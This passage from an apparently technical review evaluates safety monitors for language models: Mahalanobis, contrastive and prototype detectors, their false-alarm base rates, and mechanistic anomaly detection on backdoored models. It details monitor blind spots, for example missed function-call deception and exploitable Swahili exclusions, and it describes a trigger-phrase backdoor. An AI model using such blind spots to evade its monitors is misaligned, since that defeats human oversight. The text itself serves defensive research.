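| Reported average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the reported average from 38.8% to 44.8%. That average includes kinds of harm the classifier had trained on. Recall on the seven unseen failures alone rose from 31.3% to 38.1%.

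Much of the gain came from jailbreaks, where recall rose by 18.4 percentage points. The monitor still missed more than 90% of cases of insecure code and the two kinds of function-call deception, in which conversations look most like routine work.

Perplexity is another measure of unusualness. Feng and colleagues trained a language model on safe conversations and measured how poorly, on average, it predicted the tokens in each new one. This did better than the Mahalanobis distance on sycophancy, because flattery affects many words. It did not help detect function-call deception. In one such conversation, the user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Only a few tokens in that conversation are surprising, and averaging dilutes them.

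Using both measures together gave the best average, though only 0.9 points above the Mahalanobis distance alone. Recall on hidden function calls fell back from 8.5% to 2.2%. Feng and colleagues also tried five classifiers at once, flagging a conversation if any of them gave it a high enough score. This did slightly worse than a single classifier because all five made nearly the same mistakes.

Allowing the classifier twice as many false alarms is a simpler way to get about the same gain as adding the detector. The classifier alone averaged 44.1% when Feng and colleagues let it flag 2% of harmless conversations instead of 1%. How the combined monitor behaves at other thresholds is less clear, because the averages at 1% in the paper's appendix don't match its main results.

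A developer could also use more varied training data. For each unseen failure, Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on the original data plus examples of the other six. On Gemma 2 9B, these classifiers caught an average of 51.8% of the failure left out, compared with 38.1% with the detector. Some of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets, since training on one kind of function-call deception helps with the other. But recall on scheming also rose to 81.6%, compared with 47.7% with the detector. The detector did slightly better on jailbreaks (64.7% against 61.2%), and both approaches failed on insecure code. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on diverse data alone. That is fair, but their results give a developer at least as much reason to collect it as to add a detector.

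### Model size

The Mahalanobis distance improved average recall on all six models. These are the reported averages, which include known harm.

| Model | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis | With both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
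| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |

Recall rose steadily with model size in the Qwen family, but in the Gemma family the combined monitors got worse between 9 and 27 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings. The rule for λ may also have contributed. With both measures added, the 27-billion-parameter monitor performed almost exactly like its classifier alone, as it would if the rule had produced a very small weight. A few borderline known harms are enough to make the weight that small.

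The paper points out that the smallest Qwen model with both measures (36.7%) matched a classifier 20 times its size without them (36.0%). This match depends heavily on scheming, where the small classifier beat the large one even without a detector, 35.8% to 24.8%. With scheming excluded, the large classifier is ahead, 37.6% to 35.7%.

### Which activations the detector used

These results use the activation at the last token of the classifier's final hidden layer. Feng and colleagues compared this with averaging the activations over tokens and with taking the maximum of each coordinate over tokens. They also tested all three options on the model before safety training. The table gives average recall on Gemma 2 9B, where the classifier alone scored 38.8%.

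| Activations from | Mean over tokens | Maximum over tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before safety training | 39.3% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
| Trained classifier | 39.3% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Only one of the six options helped much. If that is because the classifier learned to output its classification at the last token, the detector depends considerably on labelled harmful examples, even though the Gaussian is fitted only to safe ones. The 44.8% result is also somewhat optimistic because the best option was picked using the unseen failures, although those failures were kept out of the choice of λ.

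The study does not test middle layers, where Bai and colleagues got their best results. A classifier's last layer may suit the detector better than a chat model's because it doesn't have to predict the next word, but MOOD's results can't show whether it does.

In the plot of principal components described earlier, which Feng and colleagues made for the largest Qwen classifier, the relative gain was largest for failures far from the line between safe and unsafe conversations. In percentage points, however, jailbreaks gained more, going from 32.0% to 54.2%, than insecure code, which is far from the line and went from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain. The plot also shows the directions with the most variance, which the Mahalanobis distance weights least, so an input in the middle of the plot could still have a very large distance.

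### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The classifier alone flagged none of the harmless Swahili conversations, so the Mahalanobis detector caused all the Swahili false alarms described earlier. The combined monitor flagged 98.4% of these conversations, which was higher than its recall on any of the seven failures it was meant to catch. Perplexity was far less sensitive to the change of language, flagging 10.9% of them, but it still provided more than two thirds of the Mahalanobis detector's gain in average recall.

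The earlier formula for a contaminated reference set helps explain why adding 20 Swahili conversations was enough to cut the rate to 7.6%. If Swahili conversations lie 100 standard deviations from the mean and make up 20 of 50,000 reference examples, their extra score falls from 10,000 to about 2,000. The classifier's confidence that the conversation is safe can offset the remainder.

This shows that a developer can correct a known blind spot with very little data and without retraining the classifier. Recall held steady, probably because the seven failures are in English and deviate in other directions.

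But the developer has to know about each new domain first, and then has to repeat the work for Tagalog, for sheet music typed out as text and for any other domain that appears. The 20 examples came from the same kind of machine-translated text as the test, so they matched it about as closely as examples can, yet the corrected rate is still more than seven times the intended 1%. Real users in Nairobi mix Swahili with English and slang, and a detector corrected on translated text might still flag their messages.

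Intrusion detection shows the risk of letting such corrections accumulate. Security teams write rules that flag suspicious computer activity, and they add an exclusion when a rule keeps flagging something legitimate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of these rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Of the exclusions based on a file's location or name, an attacker could satisfy 64.1% just by choosing the right filename. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a type of attack.

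Like an exclusion, an addition to the reference set makes sense at the time, nothing prompts anyone to revisit it, and an attacker may be able to exploit it, in this case by writing in Swahili. An addition is also harder to inspect, because a reviewer can read an exclusion as a line of text, whereas 20 added conversations slightly change millions of covariance entries. A developer can at least keep a dated list of additions and periodically refit the detector without them to see what it would flag.

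### From a 1% false positive rate to actual alerts

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 50 of the 10,049 alerts are correct, or about one in 200. People tend to expect a much higher share, because a 1% error rate sounds small and they forget how rare harmful prompts are. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the warning about this mistake to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, who argued that intrusion detection needs a very low false alarm rate as well as high recall. The problem persists. Dhananjeyan and U cite measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day,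 of which 0.01% were real attacks.

For half of the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.005%, 200 times lower. To keep the same share of alerts correct as attacks become rarer, the false positive rate has to fall in proportion. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) illustrates this with a defence that stops 90% of attacks. If 1% of interactions are attacks and the false positive rate is 1%, 47.6% of interventions are correct. If 0.1% are attacks, the false positive rate has to be 0.1% to reach about the same figure.

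Allowing fewer false alarms reduces recall, often by a great deal. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured this for an existing safety classifier on 105 requests that the protected model had answered. The classifier caught 68% at a 10% false positive rate, 24% at 1% and none at 0.1%. Two versions with further training still caught 47% and 60% at 0.1%, so the drop to zero is not inevitable. MOOD has no results for false positive rates below 0.5%, and its held-out set is too small to set a reliable threshold for 0.1%.

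MOOD's figures give a rough estimate of what the detector adds in practice. If the 100 harmful prompts were spread evenly over the seven unseen failures, the classifier alone would catch about 31 and the combined monitor about 38, each with around 10,000 false alarms. If 5,000 of the million prompts were harmless and in Swahili, the combined monitor would flag about 4,900 of them, so the seven extra detections would come with nearly 5,000 extra false alarms. The correction would reduce the Swahili alarms to about 380.

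### Blocking, review and second checks

If the service blocks every flagged prompt, it turns away about 200 harmless users for each harmful prompt it stops. That is worthwhile only if stopping a harmful prompt matters more than 200 times as much as wrongly refusing a harmless one, which is probably not true for most kinds of misuse. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) notes that deployed safety classifiers often need false positive rates below 1% because wrongly blocking ordinary users may drive them away.

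Adding the detector may still be worthwhile for the gravest harms, particularly if a false alarm affects the user less than a refusal would. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched that model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. A service could also send unusual prompts to a less capable model, so that a Swahili speaker whose prompt was wrongly flagged would get a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal.

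Human review avoids refusing anyone, but reviewing 10,049 alerts at three minutes each would take about 500 hours, or ten hours for every harmful prompt found. A team could review a sample or start with the highest scores, but prompts may well get the highest out-of-distribution scores because they are in Swahili rather than because they are harmful.

Reviewers' labels can also help set the threshold. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), a person labels every flagged input and a random sample of the rest, and the system uses these labels to keep adjusting its threshold. Its "false positives" are unusual inputs that the system accepts as ordinary, so the method limits missed anomalies, not false alarms in the sense used here. *ASAT* (2025) extends this approach by also updating the score. It assumes expert labels, and its guarantees hold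 only while the mix of inputs stays stable, which attackers have an incentive to change. If the labels are for harm, the rarity of harmful prompts is another obstacle. In the example above, 50 harmful prompts are among nearly 990,000 unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random prompts, on average, to find one.

A second automatic check can add little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a lightweight first stage screens all traffic and a stronger classifier examines only what the first stage flags. Because a flag leads to another check and not a refusal, the system can tolerate many false alarms from the first stage. In one version, the first stage flagged about 10% of traffic. The final system uses a linear probe on the model's activations as its first stage, and the system as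 a whole flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design in which the probe has two thresholds and a language model, which requires more computation, decides the cases that fall between them.

A Mahalanobis detector would suit the first stage, since it needs just as little compute and 10,000 false alarms are only 1% of traffic. The second stage is harder because a classifier trained on known harms would tend to clear the prompts that only the detector caught. A general language model with written rules might do better, but the ones Feng and colleagues tried performed poorly. With Gemma 2 9B, this approach had an average recall of 18.2%, although it caught 14.7% of hidden function calls, more than any other method. The other five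 models caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate. All of these models were small and had no safety training, so a current frontier model would probably be a much better second stage.

The service can also check fewer prompts. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends concentrating on high-stakes decisions, because attacks make up a larger share of the cases there. Suppose 10,000 of the million prompts, including 50 of the 100 harmful ones, lead the assistant to send an email or move money. With the same recall and false positive rate, a monitor that checks only these 10,000 would raise about 125 alerts, of which 25 would be correct. A person could read all of the alerts in a little over six hours.

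## Detectors that also use harmful examples

An operator who has some labelled harmful examples can use them to calculate the distance itself, without training a separate classifier and adding its score to the detector's. Bai and colleagues did this with ten harmful prompts. The usual method fits one Gaussian to harmless activations and another to harmful ones, then compares a new input's distances to the two.

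### Comparing two distances

The contrastive score is the difference between the squared Mahalanobis distances:

s(x) = D²_safe(x) − D²_harm(x)

The first distance uses the mean and covariance of the harmless examples, μ_safe and Σ_safe, and the second uses those of the harmful examples, μ_harm and Σ_harm. A high score means that the input lies closer to the harmful examples. From the formula for the Gaussian density,

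log [p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)] = ½ s(x) + ½ log(det Σ_safe / det Σ_harm)

The last term is the same for every input, so s(x) ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

If both Gaussians share one covariance matrix Σ, each squared distance expands to

xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x − 2μᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

The first term is the same for both classes, so it cancels in the difference:

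s(x) = 2(μ_harm − μ_safe)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + μ_safeᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_safe − μ_harmᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_harm

The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, so the score is a linear classifier, known as linear discriminant analysis. It has the same form as a linear probe, but its weights come directly from the means and the covariance matrix. An operator can compute the 4,096 weights once and then discard the matrix.

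With separate covariances the first terms don't cancel, and the score keeps a quadratic part:

xᵀ (Σ_safe⁻¹ − Σ_harm⁻¹) x

The boundary between the classes is then curved, and the score of an input far from both classes depends heavily on which class has the wider spread.

Suppose that in one dimension harmless inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful inputs have mean 4. The table gives the scores when the harmful inputs have standard deviation 1 and when they have standard deviation 2.

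| Input | Position | One-class score | Contrastive, equal spread | Contrastive, harmful spread doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harmless | 0 | 0 | −16 | −4 |
| Typical harmful | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Unfamiliar harmless | −6 | 36 | −64 | 11 |
| Unfamiliar harmless | 10 | 100 | 64 | 91 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the one-class detector flags scores above 6.6. The contrastive detector flags scores above 0, or above 1.4 in the last column because of the determinant term. The harmless input at −6 is far from both means, so the one-class detector flags it. When the two Gaussians have equal spread, the contrastive detector does not flag it because it is even further from the harmful mean.

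The detector flags the harmless input at 10 because it happens to be unusual in the same direction as known harm. Doubling the harmful spread changes the result for the input at −6, because its distance of 10 from the harmful mean is then only five standard deviations. A collection that mixes many kinds of attack could easily have this wider spread, and the contrastive detector would then flag most unfamiliar inputs, much like a one-class detector.

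When the harmless and harmful Gaussians share a covariance in 4,096 dimensions, the score depends only on an input's position along one direction. Suppose the harmless and harmful means are 4 standard deviations apart, and a harmless Swahili conversation lies 100 standard deviations from the harmless mean in a random direction. Its shift toward or away from the harmful mean is typically about 100/√4,096, or 1.6 standard deviations, less than the 2 needed to reach the midpoint.

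By the same calculation, a new attack will also get an ordinary score if it differs from harmless inputs in a direction unrelated to the known attacks. The contrastive score avoids false alarms on harmless novelty by ignoring most kinds of novelty, so it again depends on harmful examples that somebody has already collected.

### Whether one-class detectors mistake novelty for harm

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The detector keeps a memory of representations of unsafe content, drawn from safety policies instead of harmful examples, and updates it during use to keep up with new jailbreaks. It needs no access to the protected model's activations, so it also works with a commercial model that the operator can't inspect. Nian and colleagues report that it was more accurate and faster than earlier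 methods on several jailbreak benchmarks. A second version combines the memory with a prompt to defend the model as well as detect attacks.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested JailDAM on unfamiliar harmless inputs. The tested version scores inputs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder trains only on harmless inputs, so a large rebuilding error suggests that an input is unusual.

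The detector had an AUROC of 0.913 against harmful requests when its reference set was general questions about images. The AUROC fell to 0.706 when Hua and colleagues added harmless questions about medical scans and harmless text-only instructions to the test. For every 100 harmful inputs it caught, the detector raised about 5 false alarms in the first test and 76 in the second. Some of the extra false alarms come from the larger number of harmless inputs, which would not by itself lower the AUROC.

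The medical questions were the main problem because their average error was 0.166, slightly above the 0.158 for harmful inputs and well above the 0.099 for familiar harmless ones. The text-only instructions were also new, but their errors stayed low. This fits the earlier finding that another one-class detector for such models classified questions about art and mathematics as ordinary.

The test may be somewhat unfair to JailDAM, because the description of the tested version doesn't mention the memory or its updates. The test is also only indirect evidence about Gaussian detectors. However, Hua and colleagues fit a one-class Mahalanobis detector to layer 16 of the vision-language model LLaVA, using 414 harmless examples. On the kind of test used for JailDAM, its AUROC was 0.994, compared with JailDAM's 0.955.

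They take such high scores as a sign that the test was too easy, because the harmless and harmful collections formed clearly separate clusters in a plot of the activations. That seems right, but they did not report how the Gaussian detector scored the medical questions.

### Representational Contrastive Scoring

The method that Hua and colleagues propose instead starts from the activation of the last prompt token at a middle layer. A small neural network reduces its 4,096 numbers to 256. They train this network to keep examples from the same dataset together and to push the harmless and harmful centres apart. They then fit a separate Gaussian to each dataset, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, and compute

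score(x) = distance to nearest harmless dataset − distance to nearest harmful dataset

A second version needs no covariance matrix. It replaces each distance with the distance to the 50th nearest example of that class.

The Gaussian version uses unsquared distances, which changes the ranking. An input at distances 3 and 1 from the harmless and harmful means scores 2, while one at distances 10 and 9 scores only 1. Squaring the distances would reverse the order, with scores of 8 and 19. The score is therefore not monotonically related to the likelihood ratio in general, although Hua and colleagues describe it that way. The unsquared version may still be a sensible choice, because it gives less extreme scores to inputs far from both means.

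To choose the layer, they used 100 pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning, one harmless and one harmful. They measured how well each layer separated the two groups, and the degree of separation correlated strongly with detection performance (above 0.8). The best layers were 14 to 16 of 32 in LLaVA and 20 to 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL. Unpaired data gave nearly the same layers in LLaVA, so an operator may not need such carefully matched prompts.

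The training set had 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful examples. Nearly all the test inputs came from other collections, and the one collection used for both training and testing supplied different types of attack for each. The table gives averages over 20 runs for the contrastive methods, using layer 16 of LLaVA and layer 22 of Qwen2.5-VL.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
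| JailDAM | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with a second, harmful autoencoder | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| Gaussian contrast, LLaVA | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Gaussian contrast, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| Neighbour contrast, LLaVA | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Neighbour contrast, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.961 | 96.3% | 18.7% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence for using harmful examples, because they use the same features and type of network. The second autoencoder is trained on harmful inputs, and the score is the difference between the two autoencoders' reconstruction errors. At the chosen thresholds, most of the gain was in recall, and the false positive rate hardly changed. The other rows also change the features, and the comparison doesn't include a one-class Gaussian detector. We therefore can't tell how much of the AUROC of 0.986 came from contrasting harmful with harmless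 examples.

False positive rates of 10–24% are far too high for a service that blocks what it flags. Hua and colleagues set the threshold on held-out training data to balance recall against false alarms. They suggest that an operator could keep the false positive rate below 1% with a stricter threshold, but they don't report the recall this would give. A threshold set to flag less than 1% of familiar harmless data would also tend to flag more than 1% of unfamiliar data, as Tehabsim and colleagues found for other detectors.

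When the activations were not reduced to 256 numbers, the Gaussian version's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 79.1% on LLaVA and from 88.7% to 50.6% on another model, InternVL3. Each training dataset had 150 to 550 examples, which is very few for estimating a covariance matrix in thousands of dimensions, even with shrinkage. Averaging over all tokens instead of using the last one also lowered the AUROC on LLaVA from 0.986 to 0.738.

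### Prototypes at many layers

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, use contrastive distances at every layer of a text model. Their Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM) computes a safe mean and an unsafe mean at each layer, which they call prototypes, and a covariance matrix shared by both classes. In the standard form of this classifier, with both classes equally common, the probability that layer ℓ assigns to harm is

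p_ℓ = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_ℓ(x)/2))

The paper's formula uses unsquared distances and has no minus sign. As printed, it would make the more distant class more probable, so the missing sign is presumably a misprint.

MLPM then combines the layers:

P(harmful) = σ(w₁p₁ + … + w_L p_L)

where σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Chrabąszcz and colleagues learn the weights from the labelled training prompts, with a penalty on their total absolute size that sets many of them to exactly zero. This replaces the choice of a single layer with a choice learned from labels. In Mistral the largest weights fell on middle layers, and in OLMo2 on the last ones. A small subset of layers worked better than either one layer or all of them.

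The researchers trained MLPM on WildGuardMix and tested it on eight collections of harmful and harmless prompts. They report the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful). MLPM's average score ranged from 86.0 to 90.2 across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. WildGuard, the best of five safety classifiers, scored 88.9, so MLPM beat it on one of the four models.

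The covariance matrix contributed more than the additional layers. With only Llama's last layer, F1 rose from 77.2 with ordinary distance to 86.3 with Mahalanobis distance. Using several layers raised it further to 88.3. Because the classes share a covariance matrix, MLPM is a linear classifier at each layer, so these results provide little evidence about detection based only on distance from harmless data.

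MLPM also did well on WildGuardMix with about 1,000 training examples. Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of dedicated safety classifiers. With so few examples the method depends on regularisation, for which they use a ridge-type estimate. Results varied less between runs as the training set grew.

They report that MLPM flags about 1% of harmless prompts. It flagged a larger share of them on WildGuardMix, where they had the system refuse every flagged prompt. On Llama, the share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 36.2% to 15.5%, while the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 2.5% to 5.9%.

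### Following the distances through a response

TrajGuard, from Liu and colleagues, compares the two distances while the model writes its answer. At each of eight layers, it projects the activations onto their top 64 principal components, then fits one Gaussian to 8,000 harmless instructions and another to 10,000 harmful ones. Each Gaussian has at least 125 examples per dimension, but TrajGuard still adds a ridge term.

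Scores for single tokens are noisy, so TrajGuard smooths them over a window of eight tokens, discarding extreme values, and averages the eight layers to get r_t. It then updates a running score:

p_t = 0.2 r_t + 0.8 p_{t−1}

If the running score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses generation and uses a language model to classify the partial answer as harmful or safe. In the main tests, the classifying model was the protected model itself. If it classifies the answer as safe, the running score resets to zero and generation resumes.

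Without a defence, twelve kinds of jailbreak succeeded in 52–75% of attempts on average, depending on the model. TrajGuard reduced this to 2–10%. Qwen3Guard, an existing safety classifier, did nearly as well by screening the prompts, at 7–9%. The two differed more in false alarms, which rose by 1.5 percentage points with TrajGuard and 12.4 with Qwen3Guard on harmless but sensitive questions to one model.

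Much of that advantage comes from the judge. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the distances added 18.4 percentage points of false alarms on a mixture of sensitive questions and everyday instructions, while the full system added 1.0. They had set the threshold so that only about 0.5% of scores for familiar harmless inputs exceeded it. The distances triggered 0.06 judge calls per everyday instruction but 0.47 per sensitive question, so they work better as a first stage than for making the final decision.

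For most attacks, detection came after about 18 to 33 tokens, although one kind took 86 on average.

### Flagging what is far from both classes

*AdaptiveGuard* flags prompts that are far from both the safe and the unsafe mean. In the one-dimensional example, the contrastive detector with equal spread passes the input at −6, but AdaptiveGuard would flag it because it is 6 standard deviations from the nearer mean. Like the one-class detector, AdaptiveGuard is therefore sensitive to novel prompts, including harmless ones.

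AdaptiveGuard then trains its safety classifier on the flagged prompts so that the classifier can recognise similar ones later. This training changes only a small set of added weights, which helps the classifier retain what it learned before.

The main test mixed 1,050 jailbreaks in ten styles with 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. The detector's recall was 95.5% and its precision was 96.8%, which implies that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. The intended rate was 1%, because the threshold was the 99th percentile of the training scores.

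The classifier learned quickly from the flagged jailbreaks. For each style, it reached its best recall on held-out examples after a median of two updates of one prompt each, while the larger safety classifier LlamaGuard needed four. Encoded prompts and prompts in Zulu took longer. F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%.

However, every unusual input in these tests was a jailbreak. The researchers also trained the underlying model to separate ordinary prompts from 17,176 other jailbreaks, so good detection of the ten new styles may depend partly on that training. They updated the classifier only on prompts that were actually harmful, but did not describe how to check for this in real use.

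If the system flagged a harmless recipe in Zulu and learned from it as an unsafe example, it could begin to block Zulu speakers, so a person should label flagged prompts before the classifier learns from them. Even correctly labelled attacks in Zulu might lead the system to block harmless Zulu prompts, and the tests include no such prompts that would reveal the problem.

An operator can also use both scores. The system could block inputs that are clearly closer to known harm and send inputs that are far from both classes for review. Harmless but unusual inputs would still produce alerts, but fewer of them would be refused.

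### Tests on harms left out of training

The tests of these methods hold out attack styles or whole datasets, but none removes an entire subject, such as weapons, from the harmful training data. A prompt in a new jailbreak style may still contain a familiar kind of request, which a detector can recognise. For example, TrajGuard fits its harmful Gaussian to plain harmful instructions, and its tests apply jailbreaks to other harmful requests.

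Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM on one of three datasets at a time and tested it on five others. It outperformed two earlier activation-based methods on both the dataset it was trained on and the new ones. But different datasets of harmful prompts often cover many of the same subjects, so testing on new datasets mainly shows how well MLPM handles changes in source and style.

In the main test by Hua and colleagues, 150 of the 900 harmful inputs belonged to an attack type excluded from training. The Gaussian method missed about 25 of the 900 on LLaVA. Even if all of those misses were of the excluded type, the method would have caught about 125 of those 150 inputs, which is good evidence that it can generalise to some new attacks.

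A harder test used conversations in which each request looks harmless but the aim becomes more harmful over several turns. When trained without such conversations, the detector recognised only 11.2% of them, about the rate at which the contrastive methods flagged harmless inputs in the main test. Performance improved greatly after Hua and colleagues added 5 to 10 examples to the training data, and detection on the original test stayed reliable.

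But the operator first has to find those examples. According to Hua and colleagues, these conversations lie close to harmless data, so a detector that looks for inputs far from both classes would probably miss them too.

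## Hidden triggers and abnormal behaviour on ordinary-looking inputs

Some inputs contain no harmful request but still cause the model to misbehave. This can happen when someone plants a backdoor by training the model to misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. Min and colleagues tested one backdoored model that answers everyday questions sensibly but replies "You are stupid!" when the words "Discussing OpenAI" come before a question about database design. Testing the model on ordinary questions would miss the problem, and a safety classifier would find nothing harmful in the prompt.

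Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that a model produces for internal reasons that are unusual compared with those on a reference set. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which uses the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts that a camera will show the diamond in place. Normally it predicts this because the diamond is still there, but if somebody has tampered with the camera, it predicts the same picture for a different reason. The proposal is to find the normal reason using examples without tampering, then test whether that reason also explains the prediction on a new example.

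Nobody can yet write down such a reason for most of what a large language model does, so many experiments instead measure how far the activations are from those of the reference set. Activations depend on both the text and how the model processes it, so a large Mahalanobis distance could come from either. A mechanistic detector should flag only abnormal processing. That includes the database question, which the model processes abnormally even though it is close to ordinary text. The soup recipe in Swahili should not be flagged, because the model may process it normally even though the text is unusual.

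### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In December 2023, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues described a test with two invented characters, Alice and Bob, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentions Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 = 36.

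At each layer, Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe on Alice's easy questions to predict the correct answer. For each input, the probes give a short vector with one number per layer, and the detector fits a Gaussian to these vectors rather than to the activations themselves. The method needs correct answers to easy questions but no examples of Bob.

The reference set contained only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, while the test used the hardest quarter from both characters. This matters because people can check a model's answers only on questions they can solve themselves, and they most need a monitor on the questions they can't. Alice's hard questions are also OOD, so the detector has to flag Bob's questions without flagging Alice's for being hard.

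Average AUROCs over 11 of the 12 datasets ranged from 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. The easy part of the twelfth had only one correct answer, so no probe could learn from it. One of the best probes scored above 0.99 on eight datasets and between 0.79 and 0.88 on the other three, where the models had not learned to behave very differently for Bob.

These figures compare Alice's hard questions with Bob's hard questions, so they don't show whether an operator could set a usable threshold. Suppose scores average 0 on Alice's easy questions, 3 on her hard ones and 6 on Bob's hard ones, all with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC on the hard questions would be 0.98, but a threshold that flags 1% of Alice's easy questions would flag about 75% of her hard ones. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the threshold difficult to choose.

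They also tried the simplified relative distance, which had worked better than the plain distance for Bai and colleagues. Here it lowered the average AUROC for every type of probe, for instance from 0.95 to 0.89. On a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, the AUROC of one probe type fell from 0.993 to 0.71. The score may have done badly because it treats movement along a shared direction as ordinary, and probes at neighbouring layers probably rise and fall together.

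All these results may have a simpler explanation. Every reference prompt contained the name Alice, and every anomalous one contained the name Bob. The *MAD research update* from EleutherAI, the research group behind the test, points out that a detector could get a perfect score by detecting which name is in the prompt.

### Names the detector has not seen

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made that shortcut harder by replacing each name with a group of 16. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test set used twelve others from each group. The shift from easy to hard questions stayed the same. With a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B, the extra names improved detection on only one dataset and often made it much worse, so the earlier detectors had probably relied partly on the names.

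A detector can legitimately make some use of the names. The model has to recognise a Bob-like name to give Bob's answer, so a detector that picks up on this recognition is detecting part of the abnormal mechanism, not just an unfamiliar word.

Johnston and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian to the activations at each layer and compared this method with many alternatives. Attribution features estimate the effect on the model's answer of altering each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part). Probe-shift features estimate how much such changes would disturb a probe that predicts the model's answers. The local outlier factor is the density comparison described earlier. The table gives average AUROCs.

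| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Diagonal Mahalanobis | not reported | 0.729 |
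| Sparse autoencoder | Number of features never active in the reference set | not reported | 0.737 |

A method that also used the unlabelled test inputs did better, scoring 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It looks for directions in which the test inputs vary more than the reference set does. An operator could do something similar after collecting a batch of traffic, but this would not help with the first triggered prompt.

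Detection performance differed sharply between subjects, which the overall averages don't show. On arithmetic, the average AUROC over all detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 on both models, and the best detectors were close to perfect. On the other subjects, the average ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 on Mistral and from 0.42 to 0.53 on Llama.

Some of the failures are only weak evidence against the detectors. Llama had not learned Bob's mistakes on three of the five non-arithmetic datasets, so there was little abnormal behaviour to find. In a fourth, on the populations of cities, the correct answer for Alice was always "yes" in the easy questions and always "no" in the hard ones. The fifth dataset, on whether a review is positive, has neither problem. Both models had learned Bob's rule of looking for words from a list of positive ones, yet the average AUROC was 0.53 on Llama and 0.49 on Mistral.

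Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer by accident, and Johnston and colleagues report these cases separately. With the Mahalanobis distance on activations, the AUROC on Mistral was 0.83 when Bob and Alice agreed and 0.79 when they disagreed. On Llama it was 0.75 and 0.71. The detector evidently wasn't responding to the wrong answer itself. It may have responded to Bob's rule, which the model could be applying in both cases, or just to the kind of name in the prompt, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

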